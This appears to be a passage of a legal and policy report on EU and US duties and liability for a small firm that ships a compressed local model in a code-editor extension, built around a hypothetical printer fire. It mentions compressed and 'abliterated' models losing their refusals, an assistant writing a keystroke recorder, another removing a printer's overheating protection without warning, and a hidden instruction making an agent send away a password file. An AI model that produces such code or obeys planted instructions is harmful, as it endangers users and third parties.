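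## European Union duties for building a small model into a product

A model file cannot be used without a program to run it and a way to send it requests. The AI Act calls the finished product an AI system, and that system has its own provider. The six-person company is the provider of its extension, even though it did far too little training to become the provider of a model.

As with models, the provider is whoever develops the system and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The company is the provider even though it got the model for free, and whether or not it charges for the extension. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) include a similar case, in which a company retrains another firm's generative system and puts the result into service under its own name. That company becomes the provider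 of the new system, and the other firm remains responsible for the original. The guidelines aren't binding, but national authorities will probably follow them. A company outside the EU has the same duties if it sells its product there.

A customer that uses the extension for work is a deployer. A software firm with 30 programmers is one deployer, since employees acting on their employer's instructions don't count separately. A freelancer is also a deployer, because the Commission treats any activity that regularly earns money as professional. Someone who programs purely as a hobby is not a deployer, but the company that provides the extension still has a provider's duties for that person's copy.

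Deployers of an ordinary code assistant have few duties under the Act. Like providers, they must help their staff learn about AI, but the Act no longer expects staff to reach a set level of knowledge. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) says that in practice this means keeping a record of training.

That change came with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems and added two prohibitions. Together with two other laws that affect the extension, the timetable is now:

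| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | AI Act: telling users about AI; marking content from new generative systems |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: reporting duties |
| 2 December 2026 | AI Act: the two new prohibitions; marking for generative systems that were on the market before August |
| 9 December 2026 | Product Liability Directive, for products placed on the market after this date |
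| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: high-risk systems in listed fields, such as employment and education |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act in full |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: high-risk systems in products that EU safety law already regulates |

### Telling users and marking text

Under Article 50, if a system interacts with people, its provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI. This duty covers a chat window or a coding agent, but not code completion. It doesn't apply where the AI is obvious, and one of the Commission's examples is a coding chatbot available only to professional developers. The company can't safely rely on this exception because it sells the extension through a public marketplace, where a twelve-year-old learning to program can install it. It would be easier to put "You are talking to an AI" at the top of the chat window. Disclosing this only in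 the terms of use isn't enough.

Developers need to take more care with agents. If the extension can post comments on a colleague's code, it has to tell the colleague that it is an AI and whom it is acting for.

Providers must also mark generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect, and provide a way to check for the marks. Source code is exempt, including comments that form part of it, so the extension's completions don't need a mark. But the exemption doesn't cover ordinary text, such as a user manual that a customer writes using the chat window. The company can use any marking method that the model's developer built in, but remains responsible for whether it works. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that the EU's voluntary code of practice generally calls for several layers of marking. That would be a lot of work for a company of six people, and a mark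 added by the extension is as easy to avoid as a bundled filter.

Assistive editing is also exempt, so a provider doesn't have to mark text that its system has only corrected for grammar, lightly polished or translated. It must mark summaries, as well as rewrites that change the meaning or style. Firefox's link previews are summaries, so they seem to need a mark. Mozilla could argue that the previews are momentary and nobody stores them. The Commission allows an exemption for such content if marking isn't feasible and users know that it comes from an AI, although its examples are video games and virtual reality.

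The maximum fines are the same as for models, except that a small or medium-sized company faces the lower of the two limits, the fixed sum or the share of turnover. A company with €1 million in annual sales can therefore be fined at most 3 percent of that, or €30,000. National authorities enforce these rules against the six-person company. The Commission's AI Office generally enforces them where one company makes both the general-purpose model and the product, as Microsoft does with Phi-4-mini and Edge.

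None of this affects what the model will help with. A correctly labelled extension can still write the keystroke recorder.

### The prohibitions in force since 2 December 2026

The Act now prohibits AI systems that produce realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. These bans matter for small image generators, which offenders like to run offline, but will rarely affect a model that only writes text.

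A provider may not sell or give away a system intended to produce such material. The ban covers other image generators only if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result, users can get it without "significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Deployers break the ban only if they use a system to produce such material.

This is the closest the AI Act comes to requiring a small model to refuse anything. The European Union lists refusal training, cleaned training data, and filters on prompts and outputs as possible safeguards. The safeguards should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the model from producing the material, or make that sufficiently unlikely, even when users try foreseeable ways around them. A product maker that compressed an image generator and never checked whether it still refused would struggle to show that its safeguards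 meet this standard.

It is less clear how much tampering a provider has to anticipate. Turning off "safe mode" in a settings menu is hardly a significant technical modification, so a bundled filter with an off switch probably isn't enough. Retraining the weights probably is significant, but downloading someone else's adapter and loading it with one click could be argued either way. The European Union makes some allowance for local models. After reports of misuse, a provider has to take only the corrective measures that are reasonable for how it released the system, and the European Union gives open-source releases as the example.

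### When a customer turns the extension into a high-risk system

The heaviest duties in the Act concern high-risk systems. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as choosing whom to hire or grading students. Others are safety components of EU-regulated products that need an outside safety check. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test accuracy and robustness, keep technical documentation, and provide for logging and human oversight.

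These rules usually don't apply to a small model in an appliance. The Omnibus clarifies that convenience features, such as a chat assistant that explains a gas boiler's error codes, aren't safety components. But an AI that decides when to shut off the gas is a safety component, because people could get hurt if it failed.

A code assistant isn't high-risk either, but a customer can make it high-risk. Suppose a recruitment agency buys the extension and uses its chat window to score job applicants' programming tests. Under Article 25, whoever changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk takes over as its provider. The agency would then have all the duties of a high-risk system's provider, for a model it didn't choose and may not know how to test.

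The six-person company would no longer be the provider of the agency's system, but it would have to cooperate by supplying documentation, telling the agency about known limitations and failures, and giving it technical access for testing. The company avoids these duties if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the extension into a high-risk system, and a sentence in the customer agreement should be enough to do that.

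Article 25 requires a company that builds a high-risk product, such as a program that grades exams on a school's own laptops, to have a written agreement with the supplier of its AI model. The agreement must cover the information and help the company needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The company would therefore need an agreement with Google to use a Gemma 4 model that counts as general-purpose, and Google is unlikely to negotiate one with every small firm that downloads its weights. The company wouldn't need an agreement for a free and open-source model with too little training to count as general-purpose, though such a model might grade exams worse. The Omnibus added fines for breaking these duties.

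According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a provider that has lawfully placed at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the rules begin can keep supplying the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A significant change to the design ends this exemption. Replacing the model inside a program is probably a significant change, so a provider may have a reason to keep an old model when a safer one is available.

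### Open-source systems

The AI Act's exemption for systems released under free and open-source licences does not cover the prohibitions, Article 50 or the high-risk rules, which together contain nearly all the Act's duties for systems. If the company published the whole extension under Apache 2.0, it would avoid little more than the duty to train its staff.

Article 50 doesn't apply to a component published on its own, such as a model or a guard, because a component isn't a system. The Commission still encourages people who publish models to build in marking where feasible and proportionate, because it would help the companies that use the models.

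### Software under the new Product Liability Directive

The rules described so far are mostly for authorities to enforce. For injured people seeking compensation, the main change is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive. It replaces a 1985 directive and makes manufacturers strictly liable, so an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

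Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on a laptop or a server, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The old law continues to cover products placed on the market before 9 December 2026, and the new law covers those placed on the market after that date. An older product counts as new if an update substantially modifies it, so the new law could cover an extension first sold in 2025 if the company later gives it a riskier model.

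Only people can claim, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage.

| What happens | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A defect in the extension leads to a customer's injury | Yes, including medically recognised psychological harm |
| The extension's agent deletes family photos that have no backup | Yes |
| The agent deletes a client's source code | No, because the data are for professional use |
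| A thief steals patients' records through a security hole in suggested code | Not the leak itself, though data protection law may help |
| Bad suggestions cost a customer sales | No, this is purely economic loss |
| A model invents a crime and attributes it to a senator | Probably not, unless it makes her ill |

The last case is doubtful because of a 2023 French ruling. *The New EU Product Liability Reform* (Michot and Kristensen, 2026) reports that France's highest civil court accepted a claim under the 1985 directive for losses from a damaged reputation. The new directive allows compensation for "only" the listed types of damage, and reputation isn't among them.

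Where the directive applies, a manufacturer can't limit its liability to an injured person by contract, and national law can't cap it. The "as is" clauses in model licences are therefore no defence to such a claim.

### Free models and the companies that ship them

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who compresses a model and uploads it to Hugging Face is not liable. If the six-person company builds that file into its extension, it is liable for defects in the file.

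It is harder to say whether the exclusion protects large developers. A free product can still be commercial, and the European Union gives the example of products that companies supply in a sponsoring campaign. Google gives Gemma 4 away but also sells cloud services that customers can run it on, so a claimant could argue that the release is part of its business. Meta can't use the exclusion for Llama 3.2 if courts decide that the licence's restrictions on use mean the model isn't free and open-source. A model also may not count as open-source software if its developer keeps the training code and data private, because the directive describes such software as having openly shared source code.

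A developer might also argue that weights are information, not a product. The directive excludes information, including e-books and "the mere source code of software". This argument seems weak for a file that people download to run. No court has ruled on these points under the new law.

If both the company and the model's developer are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from either. Whichever pays can then try to recover a share from the other. A small software maker can ask a larger customer to give up that right. For example, if a big editor company bundled the six-person company's model, the two could agree that the editor company wouldn't recover a share from the smaller one. An injured person could still sue either company.

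When a manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. If there is no such business to sue, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. The same applies to an online marketplace, but only if an average consumer would think the marketplace, or someone under its control, was the seller.

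### Continuing control through updates

A manufacturer normally isn't liable for a defect that appears after the product has left its control, but a software company that can still send updates has kept control, so it remains liable for defects its updates introduce. If the six-person company replaces a good model file with one that refuses less, it can't defend itself by arguing that the first version was safe. It can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed to keep the product safe. A customer who carelessly ignores an available update may receive less compensation, or none.

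This creates an odd incentive to ship local models with no means of updating them, because a company that gives up control also gives up some of its later liability. The directive doesn't require anyone to provide updates. The advantage is limited, because the company is still liable for defects present at release, which usually include a model's failure to refuse harmful requests.

### Presumptions that help the injured person

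Proving that a model is defective could be expensive, so the directive allows courts to presume it. A court must do so if:

- the company fails to hand over relevant evidence that it has to disclose;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage;
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use.

A court must also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The European Union gives machine learning as an example of a complex technology, and claimants can benefit without explaining how an AI system works. The company can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

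Michot and Kristensen point out that breaking the safety requirements of the AI Act or the Cyber Resilience Act can trigger a presumption. The presumption would help someone injured by a high-risk system that its provider had never tested, but it would do little for someone injured by an ordinary code assistant, because no rule in the AI Act requires a code assistant to refuse dangerous requests.

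### National laws

A directive takes effect through national laws, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass them. In June, only about a third had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there can't rely on the directive alone to sue a private company. Courts would have to apply the existing national law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as the wording allows. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether those older laws cover downloaded software. The directive leaves member states little freedom to set different rules, but Michot and Kristensen expect that differences could lead claimants to look for the most favourable country.

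### A printer fire

Suppose the company releases a new version of its extension in January 2027, in a country that has passed the new law. The extension's 4-bit model refuses far fewer dangerous requests than the original model, and nobody has tested it. A hobbyist whose 3D printer keeps stopping because of its overheating protection asks the extension to remove the protection from the printer's software. The original model would have refused and warned about fire. The 4-bit model writes the code without comment. The printer catches fire, and the hobbyist is badly burned.

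The liability rules cover both the burns and the damage to the hobbyist's home. The dispute would mainly be about whether the extension was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The hobbyist could argue that people expect an AI assistant to warn them before it disables a fire protection, and that the company should have foreseen such requests. The company could reply that a code editor is supposed to do what programmers tell it. The original model's refusal would help the hobbyist but wouldn't be enough to prove a defect, since a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists.

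The company could also argue that the harm came from information. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper containing a harmful health tip was not a defective product. But the extension ran software to produce an answer for one customer, while a newspaper prints the same text for every reader, so a court could reasonably decide either way.

| Party | Best plea | Main weakness |
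|---|---|---|
| The company | The extension was safe enough, and the hobbyist caused the accident | It compressed the model and sold the result |
| The model's developer | The original refused, so the defect came later | Its licence allowed the changes |
| A volunteer who compressed the file, if the company didn't | The work was free, open-source and non-commercial | Little, unless the volunteer earned money from it |
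| The marketplace | It only connected buyer and seller | It may have looked like the seller |

Whether the company tested the model wouldn't by itself decide its liability, but the failure to test would matter if the company argued that nobody could have discovered the defect. That defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available at the time, not on what the company knew. By the end of 2026, researchers had published several studies of 4-bit models that no longer refused some requests, and the company could have compared its file with the original in an afternoon. Member states can also exclude this defence for some products.

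The developer is in a stronger position because it can show that its own model refused the request and that the company's design choices caused the problem. The best argument against the developer is that it kept control of the model. Under the directive, a manufacturer controls a modification if it "authorises or consents to" it, and an Apache licence gives everyone permission to modify the model. Read literally, that would make the developer responsible for every compressed copy. A court would probably avoid this result. The European Union explains that merely making integration technically possible, or not prohibiting it, doesn't count as consent, and the same reasoning could apply to modification. But a licence gives explicit permission, so the argument that the developer kept control has some chance of succeeding.

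One advantage of running the model locally is that the file is still on the hobbyist's laptop, whereas the provider of a hosted model might have replaced the version that gave the answer. An expert can give the hobbyist's file and the original the same request several times and compare the answers. The company can ask the court for the hobbyist's log in return.

Even if the extension was defective, the court could reduce the compensation or refuse it because the hobbyist was at fault for removing the protection. A large reduction seems likely. A neighbour injured in the same fire would have a stronger claim, because the directive doesn't let a company pay less when a third party, here the hobbyist, also contributed. The victim of the keystroke recorder would have the weakest claim, because stolen passwords and money are privacy and economic losses, which the directive doesn't cover.

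People with such losses can still sue under national negligence or contract law that exists independently of the directive. In a negligence case, the claimant has to show carelessness, so the missing test would count directly against the company. Whichever law applies, the company is the most likely of the four parties to be liable, but it may not have the money to pay. Member states may set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies but don't have to.

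### Security duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers commercial software and devices that can connect to other devices or networks. It covers an extension on an ordinary laptop even if the model works offline. The law concerns security, meaning whether attackers can use the product to break into a computer, steal data or stop it working.

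From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must check that third-party components, including free and open-source ones, don't make their products insecure. For the six-person company, this would mean checking where the model file came from, comparing its checksum with the developer's, and avoiding file formats that can run hidden code when loaded. The company must also keep a list of its software components and fix vulnerabilities during a support period that normally lasts at least five years. It must report any vulnerability it finds in a component to whoever maintains that component.

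Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting in their products, and severe security incidents, to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. This duty also covers products already on the market. In both cases, the first two deadlines are 24 hours after the manufacturer learns of the problem for an early warning and 72 hours for a fuller report.

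A hidden instruction that makes the extension's agent send away a password file would probably count as exploiting a vulnerability, because an outsider is using the product against its owner. A customer who asks for a keystroke recorder and gets one hasn't broken into anything, so the Cyber Resilience Act wouldn't require the company to report or fix the fact that its compressed model had stopped refusing such requests. The Act's rules overlap with the AI Act's only for high-risk AI. Under the European Union's Omnibus, a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements and has the necessary declaration also satisfies the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

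## United States law and the rules of app stores and model repositories

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act. A few states regulate the developers of the largest models, but small models are far below the size at which those rules apply. Companies that ship small models in products are subject to ordinary injury law, some state statutes, and the private rules of the stores and repositories that distribute their files.

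### California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations

California enacted SB 53, its law on frontier models, in September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Developers of such models must publish a report with each release and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

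By the formula the European Commission uses, a model with 3 billion parameters would reach the threshold after this many training tokens:

10²⁶ / (6 × 3 × 10⁹) ≈ 5.6 × 10¹⁵

That is 5,600 trillion tokens, about 150 times the highest count in the Commission's annex. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, but people who modify someone else's model don't seem to qualify as frontier developers. A frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power, and a modifier uses very little.

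Small models fall outside SB 53 because of their size. Releasing a model openly does not exempt it, since the law treats making a model available for "modification" or "copying" as deployment. A developer that published the weights of a frontier model would therefore have to comply. The law is also aimed at much bigger disasters than a small model is likely to cause. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

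California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but it also found that their models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that the state may then need more legislation. From January 2027, a state department must recommend every year whether to update the law's definitions. The department must keep the definitions focused on the frontier, so its review is unlikely to extend the law to models that run on phones. New York's RAISE Act and a bill passed by the Illinois legislature use the same threshold, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

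### The White House testing framework

In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which developers would let the government test the most advanced models for cybersecurity risks before release. The administration finished the details by 1 August but did not publish them. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three unnamed people who said the scheme would not apply to open-weight models.

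Eight days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the administration was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities.

More than 25 organisations then asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had shown the text to selected companies but left out most smaller and open-source developers. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check whether the exemption had changed. A change would make little difference to small models, because the first version would exempt them for being open and the second for being far behind the frontier.

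### Duty and reasonable care

American injury law comes mostly from state courts and has no computing threshold. Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the injury.

California's Civil Code, as quoted in a state Senate Judiciary Committee bill analysis, generally makes people responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill". A company that sells software to the public will usually owe this duty of care to its customers, but it is less clear whether it owes one to the victim of a customer's crime. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), California's Supreme Court confirmed that a defendant generally has no duty to protect someone from a third party unless the defendant increased the danger or had a special relationship with the victim or the third party. The victim of a keystroke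 recorder would have to argue that supplying a model that writes such programs on request increased the danger. The product maker would reply that the same model also writes ordinary software.

Reasonable care depends partly on cost. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula. A defendant is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, times the size of the loss, L:

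B < P × L

Suppose a refusal test costs $1,000 in staff time and would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $2 million injury. The expected loss is $2,000, so a careful company would run the test. Courts treat the formula as a guide and rarely have such exact numbers. But because testing a small model costs little, the formula makes it hard for product makers to justify skipping the test.

### When a chatbot is a product, and when it is defective

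Product liability doesn't require proof of carelessness, but it applies only to products, and American courts have long hesitated to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, though it suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be one.

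The best-known ruling on a chatbot takes a similar approach. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs companion chatbots, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed her product liability claims to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The judge also kept Google in the case, partly because Garcia alleged that Google had supplied a component and played a substantial part in building it into the app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court reviewed the ruling.

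Under a widely used rule, the supplier of a component that is not itself defective is liable for the finished product only if it substantially participated in integrating the component. Google had close ties with Character Technologies, whereas the developer of an open-weight model may never have heard of the company that uses it. If the original weights are defective, however, the developer can be liable even if it took no part in the integration.

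Under the California Supreme Court's decision in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a product's design is defective if the product is less safe than ordinary consumers expect or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. For the second test, once the injured person has shown that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. A product maker could argue that 4-bit storage lets the model run on cheap laptops, but it would struggle to weigh this benefit against the loss of refusals if it never measured that loss. A product can also be defective if it lacks a warning about a danger the manufacturer knew or should have known about.

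Warnings helped OpenAI in a defamation case, *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzlement, but the journalist didn't believe it. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, relying in part on its notices that the system could make mistakes. A product maker that shows no such notice would have a weaker defence. In October 2025, the activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over false accusations he said its models had made, including the open-weight model Gemma. His suit is therefore more relevant to open-weight models.

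### Causation and changes made by other people

The injured person must show that the model's answer contributed to the harm. If the answer was code that also appeared on the first page of a web search, the defendant can argue that the model made no difference. The defendant can also argue that the user was at fault. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. OpenAI replied that his misuse of the product had caused or contributed to his death, and cited its terms of use. A forbidden use can still be foreseeable, so a use policy doesn't necessarily protect a developer from liability.

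States disagree about how much a manufacturer is protected when somebody else has changed its product. In New York's *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. The state's highest court held that the machine's manufacturer wasn't liable for a safe product that a customer had made dangerous, even if the change was foreseeable. Retraining a model to stop refusing requests is a similar change, so the model's developer could rely on *Robinson*.

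The same court narrowed that protection in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), in which a grocery had removed the protective cover from a meat grinder. It held that a manufacturer may still have to warn people about foreseeable changes. This suggests that a model developer should warn in the model card that compression and fine-tuning can weaken refusals, since the developer knows people will do both.

In California, misuse or modification is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. A developer that publishes weights so that people can adapt them would struggle to argue that ordinary compression meets that test. It could still argue that its original model was not defective, and a jury could put most of the fault on the modifier.

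Tort law provides little remedy for purely financial losses, so a business customer whose program ships with a security hole would usually have to rely on its contract with the product maker.

### AB 316 and the argument that the AI acted alone

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026 as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed someone. They may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law has no size or revenue threshold and no exemption for open models, so it covers a model developer, a volunteer who compresses the file, a product maker and a customer if they are sued.

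A defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of "any other person or entity". The model is neither a person nor an entity, so a jury can't assign it a share of the blame. The law creates no new duty and doesn't presume that a product is defective. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

A letter from the University of San Diego (2025) urged the governor to sign the bill because it only clarified what even its opponents agreed the law should be. If so, the bill may not change many verdicts, but it does stop a company from arguing that the model produced a harmful answer by itself, without anyone programming it. The company can still make the similar argument that it could not have foreseen the answer. Published tests make it harder to argue this about the general behavior of compressed models than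 about one strange reply.

### State laws that apply to local models

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The definition doesn't depend on where the model runs. Anyone who offers one to Californians must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users at risk to a crisis service. The law adds further duties for users known to be minors, and people harmed by a violation can sue. For a small text model, these requirements are closer to a duty to refuse than anything in the EU's AI Act. New York has a similar law, which also requires regular reminders that the user isn't talking to a human.

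SB 243 also assumes that operators know how many crisis referrals they issue, since from July 2027 they must report the previous year's total. The maker of an app that keeps everything on the phone would not know this number unless the app sent it back. The app could send the count without any of the conversation, but only if the phone had a connection and the user hadn't blocked the transmission.

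Another Californian law, AB 2013, requires developers to post a summary of their training data. It has no size threshold, so it applies to open-source developers and startups as well as the largest laboratories, as the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) pointed out when proposing to override it. It also covers substantial modifications, including fine-tuning that materially changes how a system performs. Someone who modifies a model may therefore have to describe their training data in California, even if the modification is far below the EU's one-third threshold.

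Texas's 2026 AI law is narrower. It bans developing or deploying AI with the intention of encouraging self-harm or crime, so the ban doesn't cover a company that carelessly ships a model with weak refusals. The law also protects companies that discover a violation through their own adversarial testing, which gives them a reason to test.

Consumer protection law covers false advertising whether a product runs locally or on a server. A company that advertised its 4-bit model as having "the same safety" as the original, without testing that claim, could face action from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or a state attorney general. The FTC has become less willing to pursue companies over what customers might do with a general tool. In 2024 it issued an order against Rytr, a writing assistant that could generate fake reviews, but it set the order aside in December 2025.

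### Attempts to override state law

Congress has considered several ways to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House asked again in March 2026 for a law overriding state rules that impose "undue burdens" while preserving some state powers.

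In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, including AB 2013. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that it would not block general laws or rules on offering and using AI products. Negligence and product liability law should therefore survive, as should most of SB 243. AB 316 applies specifically to AI, but it would probably survive too because it governs what a defendant can argue after an injury, not how models are built.

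Senators were negotiating a different bill in September. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported that it would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Its effect on small models would depend on which companies owe the duty and whether people could still sue under state law.

The administration has also challenged states directly. In August 2026 the Justice Department backed a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). A federal proposal also singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, July 2026).

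### What the stores and Hugging Face require

Private companies can use their own rules, without a court case, to stop a local product from reaching many people. Google Play has a specific policy on AI-generated content. Apple had no separate policy in its November 2025 guidelines and relied on general content rules and a section that covers chatbots.

| | Google Play | Apple's App Store | Hugging Face |
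|---|---|---|---|
| What the rules cover | Apps that generate content with AI | All apps; extra rules for chatbots that aren't embedded in the app itself | Models, datasets and hosted demonstrations |
| Harmful content | Developers must prevent banned content, such as sexual abuse of children and deceptive deepfakes | General ban on objectionable content; the extra rules require a filter | Bans on content such as child abuse material, malware and harassment |
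| Reports | Users must be able to report offensive output inside the app | The extra rules require a way to report content and timely responses | Anyone can report a repository |
| Sanctions | Reject, suspend or remove the app | Reject or remove the app | Label, restrict access to, disable or delete the repository |

Google's reporting rule works fairly well for a local app, because a "report" button can send a single chatbot reply with the user's consent. Apple's extra rules apply to software "not embedded in the binary". Read literally, they could cover a chatbot that downloads its model separately but not one that ships with the model inside the app, which is an odd distinction. Neither store sets a minimum refusal rate or requires a comparison with the original model.

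Both stores also miss some apps that break their rules. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found dozens of nudification apps in each store, and the companies removed some of them only after the group reported them.

In June 2022, Hugging Face restricted access to GPT-4chan, a model uploaded by the researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher, and then disabled downloads of it. Kilcher had made the model by fine-tuning GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on posts from 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for racist abuse. Hugging Face left GPT-J available. People who had already downloaded GPT-4chan kept their copies and could share them elsewhere.

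The company doesn't remove models from its repository just because they no longer refuse harmful requests. The roughly 7,000 "uncensored" and "abliterated" models that Casper counted were publicly available there. This policy is defensible because researchers use such models to study safety, and a model that never refuses isn't illegal in itself. But the repository's rules therefore do little to preserve developers' safety tuning.

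### Copies outside the stores

Android users can install apps from websites, and users of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, can install an extension from a file. Programs such as Ollama and llama.cpp need no app store. An app that has passed review may let the user load a different model later, without any review by the store. Delisting an app stops new downloads and can end updates, but it usually leaves installed copies working.

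On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign person access to two of its hosted models. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide because it couldn't check every user's nationality (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Such an order, like an EU recall, can't disable copies of a model already stored on people's laptops.

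If the printer fire happened in California, the six-person company couldn't blame the model, because the company modified and sold it. The hobbyist could sue for negligence and defective design, and the company would have to defend its 4-bit file without any test results. As in Europe, the hobbyist's own fault would count against the claim, and the original model's refusal would help its developer, which also had no part in building the extension. AB 2013 probably requires the company to publish a summary of its LoRA training data, which the EU does not require. SB 243 shouldn't apply, because it excludes bots used only for technical assistance. The editor's marketplace could remove the extension after the fire, which might hurt the company more than any fine.

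## Arguments over who should answer for harm

If the printer fire led to a lawsuit, the six-person company would probably have to pay. People who write about open-weight models disagree about whether it should, and about how much of the burden the model's developer should bear. Part of the disagreement is over the phrase "answer for harm", which can mean taking precautions before anyone gets hurt or paying compensation afterwards. A developer could have a duty to test a model carefully before release without being liable for every crime that follows.

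### Responsibility follows control

The broadest argument comes from Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal and supports open-weight models. In *Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026), he argues that whoever controlled a choice that mattered should answer for it. People, rather than the model, decide which data it can read, which tools it can use and whether somebody has to approve its actions. They make these choices at different points, and each is an opportunity to prevent harm, so several people may share responsibility for one incident.

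Buytaert holds model developers responsible for testing and release, repositories for a file's origin and integrity, product makers for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. Someone who runs a fraudulent website on Drupal is responsible for the fraud, not the Drupal project. But the project is responsible for how it handles reports of security holes, because it controls that process. Buytaert also mentions that many US states can hold a bar liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. On this view, control over an earlier step can be enough to make someone responsible if the danger was plain at the time.

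People who answer only for their own step may stop looking at anyone else's. Widder and Nafus reported signs of this in a 2023 paper based on interviews with engineers, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026). The engineers took responsibility for the components they directly controlled and could ignore harm elsewhere in the chain. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly blame another.

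Some harms also arise from how the steps combine. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a business at the end of the chain may not know about a risk: its suppliers keep what they know confidential, the suppliers don't know either, or the risk comes from how their components interact. The third reason can easily apply to lost refusals. The developer's safety tuning can work at 16 bits, and the compression tool can work as documented, while the compressed model still answers requests that the original refused.

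The same paper proposes dividing responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge and ability to prevent harm, as well as its control, but it still holds the business that uses the system primarily responsible. This mostly fixes the problem with Buytaert's argument, because the six-person company didn't know its file had lost refusals but could have checked.

### The developer's last chance

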